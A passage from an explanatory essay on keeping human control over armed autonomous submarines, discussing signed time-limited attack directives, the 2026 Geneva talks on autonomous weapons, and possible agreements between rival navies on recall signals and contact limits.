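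For an armed submarine, the document might name one frigate, mark the area where the vehicle may attack it, and let the permission lapse 24 hours after the most recent contact. It could also list events that end the permission early, such as the frigate entering a neutral port. A named officer would sign it, so investigators would know who had decided what. The officer would also have to consider outdated orders and missed contacts while the plan could still be changed.

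The medical comparison is imperfect because an advance control directive puts other people at risk, whereas a patient mostly takes the risk himself. The patient also often names a relative to interpret his wishes if something unexpected happens, but nobody aboard the vehicle can interpret the directive. Engineers must also turn each condition into something that software can detect. The software may be able to identify a neutral port from the vehicle's position, but it will have difficulty detecting that a ship has surrendered.

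Officers might also sign standard forms without much thought. A navy could guard against this by having a second officer argue for a shorter permission or by checking a sample of the documents after each patrol. There seems to be no public trial of such directives, so the case for them rests on reasoning. A directive would still have helped with the armed submarine of 1 May if somebody had included the 24-hour limit, but otherwise it would only have recorded who forgot the limit.

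### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particularly harmful weapons. On 21 November 2026, its members agreed to spend two more years working out an international instrument but did not commit to making it binding. A group of government experts will develop the text and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

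In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening them at once, and that nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel objected. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A binding treaty is therefore unlikely to come from this forum unless the main military powers change their minds. States that want one could negotiate elsewhere, but the countries most likely to build large armed submarines might not join.

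The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest. A vehicle that hunts submarines would probably not fall under the ban on targeting people, even if its target had a hundred people aboard, because it aims at the vessel. The restrictions, which the Red Cross has recommended since 2021, would matter more. They would limit how long and over how wide an area such weapons operate, and require that a human be able to intervene in time.

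Negotiators have mostly had drones in mind. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have software that takes over for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones. At 100 kilometres an hour, that takes 18 seconds. A submarine that makes contact every 72 hours is out of human control for 14,400 times as long. A rule that lets software finish an attack that a person has approved may be tolerable for drones but far too loose for submarines. To cover both, a treaty would have to limit how old an approval can be.

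### Agreements between rival navies

Rivals can agree on rules without waiting for a treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 for how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other at sea. The agreement required ships to keep clear of one another, avoid simulated attacks and use agreed signals. Officers from both sides met every year to discuss complaints. In their 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems and suggested that states mark such systems or keep them out of sensitive areas.

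Underwater vehicles would need additional rules. Two governments could promise that none of their armed UUVs would go more than 48 hours without listening for orders. They could also agree to report lost vehicles, keep armed ones away from each other's missile submarines, and explain in general terms what their vehicles do when they lose contact. In a crisis, a minister could then tell his counterpart that every vehicle would receive a recall order within 48 hours if its receiver worked. Even a private exchange between naval staffs would make that statement easier to believe.

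The main objection is that such rules would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count a vehicle's torpedo tubes in port, but they can't tell from outside what its software will do. Even if the owner let them read the program, engineers could load a different one after the inspectors left. A navy would also be reluctant to reveal its lost-communications rule, because a rival could then trigger it by jamming.

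The 1972 agreement also lacked inspectors and relied on each side to notice the other's violations. This is harder under water, though a rival might still detect repeated violations. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of noticing each time a vehicle stays silent for longer than its owner promised. After 20 violations, it has a 64 percent chance of having noticed at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). A navy that valued the agreement would therefore have some reason to comply on routine patrols. It could still break the promise once at the start of a war, with a 95 percent chance of going unnoticed.

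An agreed sound signal would be easier to check. Any ship could transmit it to ask a foreign UUV to move away, and its crew could hear whether the vehicle did. The signal could help with unarmed vehicles, whose owners lose little if a rival interrupts a survey. Owners of armed vehicles would be less willing to accept it, since an enemy could use the same signal to clear a path for its fleet. The signals Washington sent to Moscow in October 1962 also show that a rule agreed between capitals is useless if it doesn't reach the submarine. Engineers would have to install and test a UUV's response before the vehicle left port.
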